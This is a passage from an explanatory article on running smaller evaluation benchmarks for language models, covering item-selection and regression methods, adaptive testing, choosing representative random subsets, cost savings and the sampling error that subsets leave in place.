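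In a reply titled *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) defend prediction for a narrower purpose. They choose items that are informative about the full score and don't duplicate each other, then use a regression that also considers pairs of items. With results from 30 earlier models, this method predicted the scores and ranking of similar models better than existing methods did. They recommend it for tracking a model during training and for experiments on models below the frontier. They advise against using it for models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such models may pass or fail every selected item. When they tested stronger models, the corrected-prediction approach worked best, as Zhang and colleagues had found.

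Adaptive testing has a related limit when none of the earlier models solved certain items. The fitted formula gives all of these items about the same maximum difficulty, even if some are harder than others. A stronger model quickly reaches them, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the item parameters with results from new models.

For a new frontier model, a random subset is a good default. Its main weakness is that a draw is occasionally unrepresentative, which would affect everyone who uses a published subset. Ling and colleagues reduce that risk by drawing 128 random subsets from a larger pool and running five existing models on the pool. They keep the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. For subsets of 10%, this lowered the average error on 44 text benchmarks from 3.17 points to 2.67. The method also had the lowest error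 of those they tested on newer and stronger models.

Adding about a third more random items would reduce the error by a similar amount. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, choosing 100 in this way takes 2,000 answers from the five existing models. The same number of answers would be enough to run 35 extra random items on 57 new models. The method is therefore most useful when those five models' results already exist, or when many people will use the subset.

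### What a smaller run saves

Running fewer items lowers a benchmark's running and grading costs but not the cost of building it. If the contract-law team from the earlier example runs ten models on 100 of its 300 items, it saves $1,000 per round with automatic grading, and the items still cost $30,000 to build. If lawyers grade every answer, it saves $21,000 per round, mostly in annotation. A subset saves annotators' time mainly when people grade the answers.

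A team can't use selection methods to decide which items to write, because the methods need the finished items and several models' results on them. A subset also can't be more informative about the wider subject than the benchmark it came from. For a model that gets 70% right, the 300 contract-law items give an interval of ±5.2 points. If a method predicts the 300-item score with a typical error of 2 points, the interval widens to about ±6.5. Reporting only the 2-point error would leave out the sampling error from the 300 items, which is larger.

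A stability test can still reduce annotation for the next edition of a benchmark. If 200 items gave the same broad ranking as 500, the makers could write 200 new ones and spend the rest of the budget on checking them. This works only if the new items vary in difficulty about as much as the old ones and the models' scores are as far apart. If newer models score closer together, 200 items will separate fewer of them.
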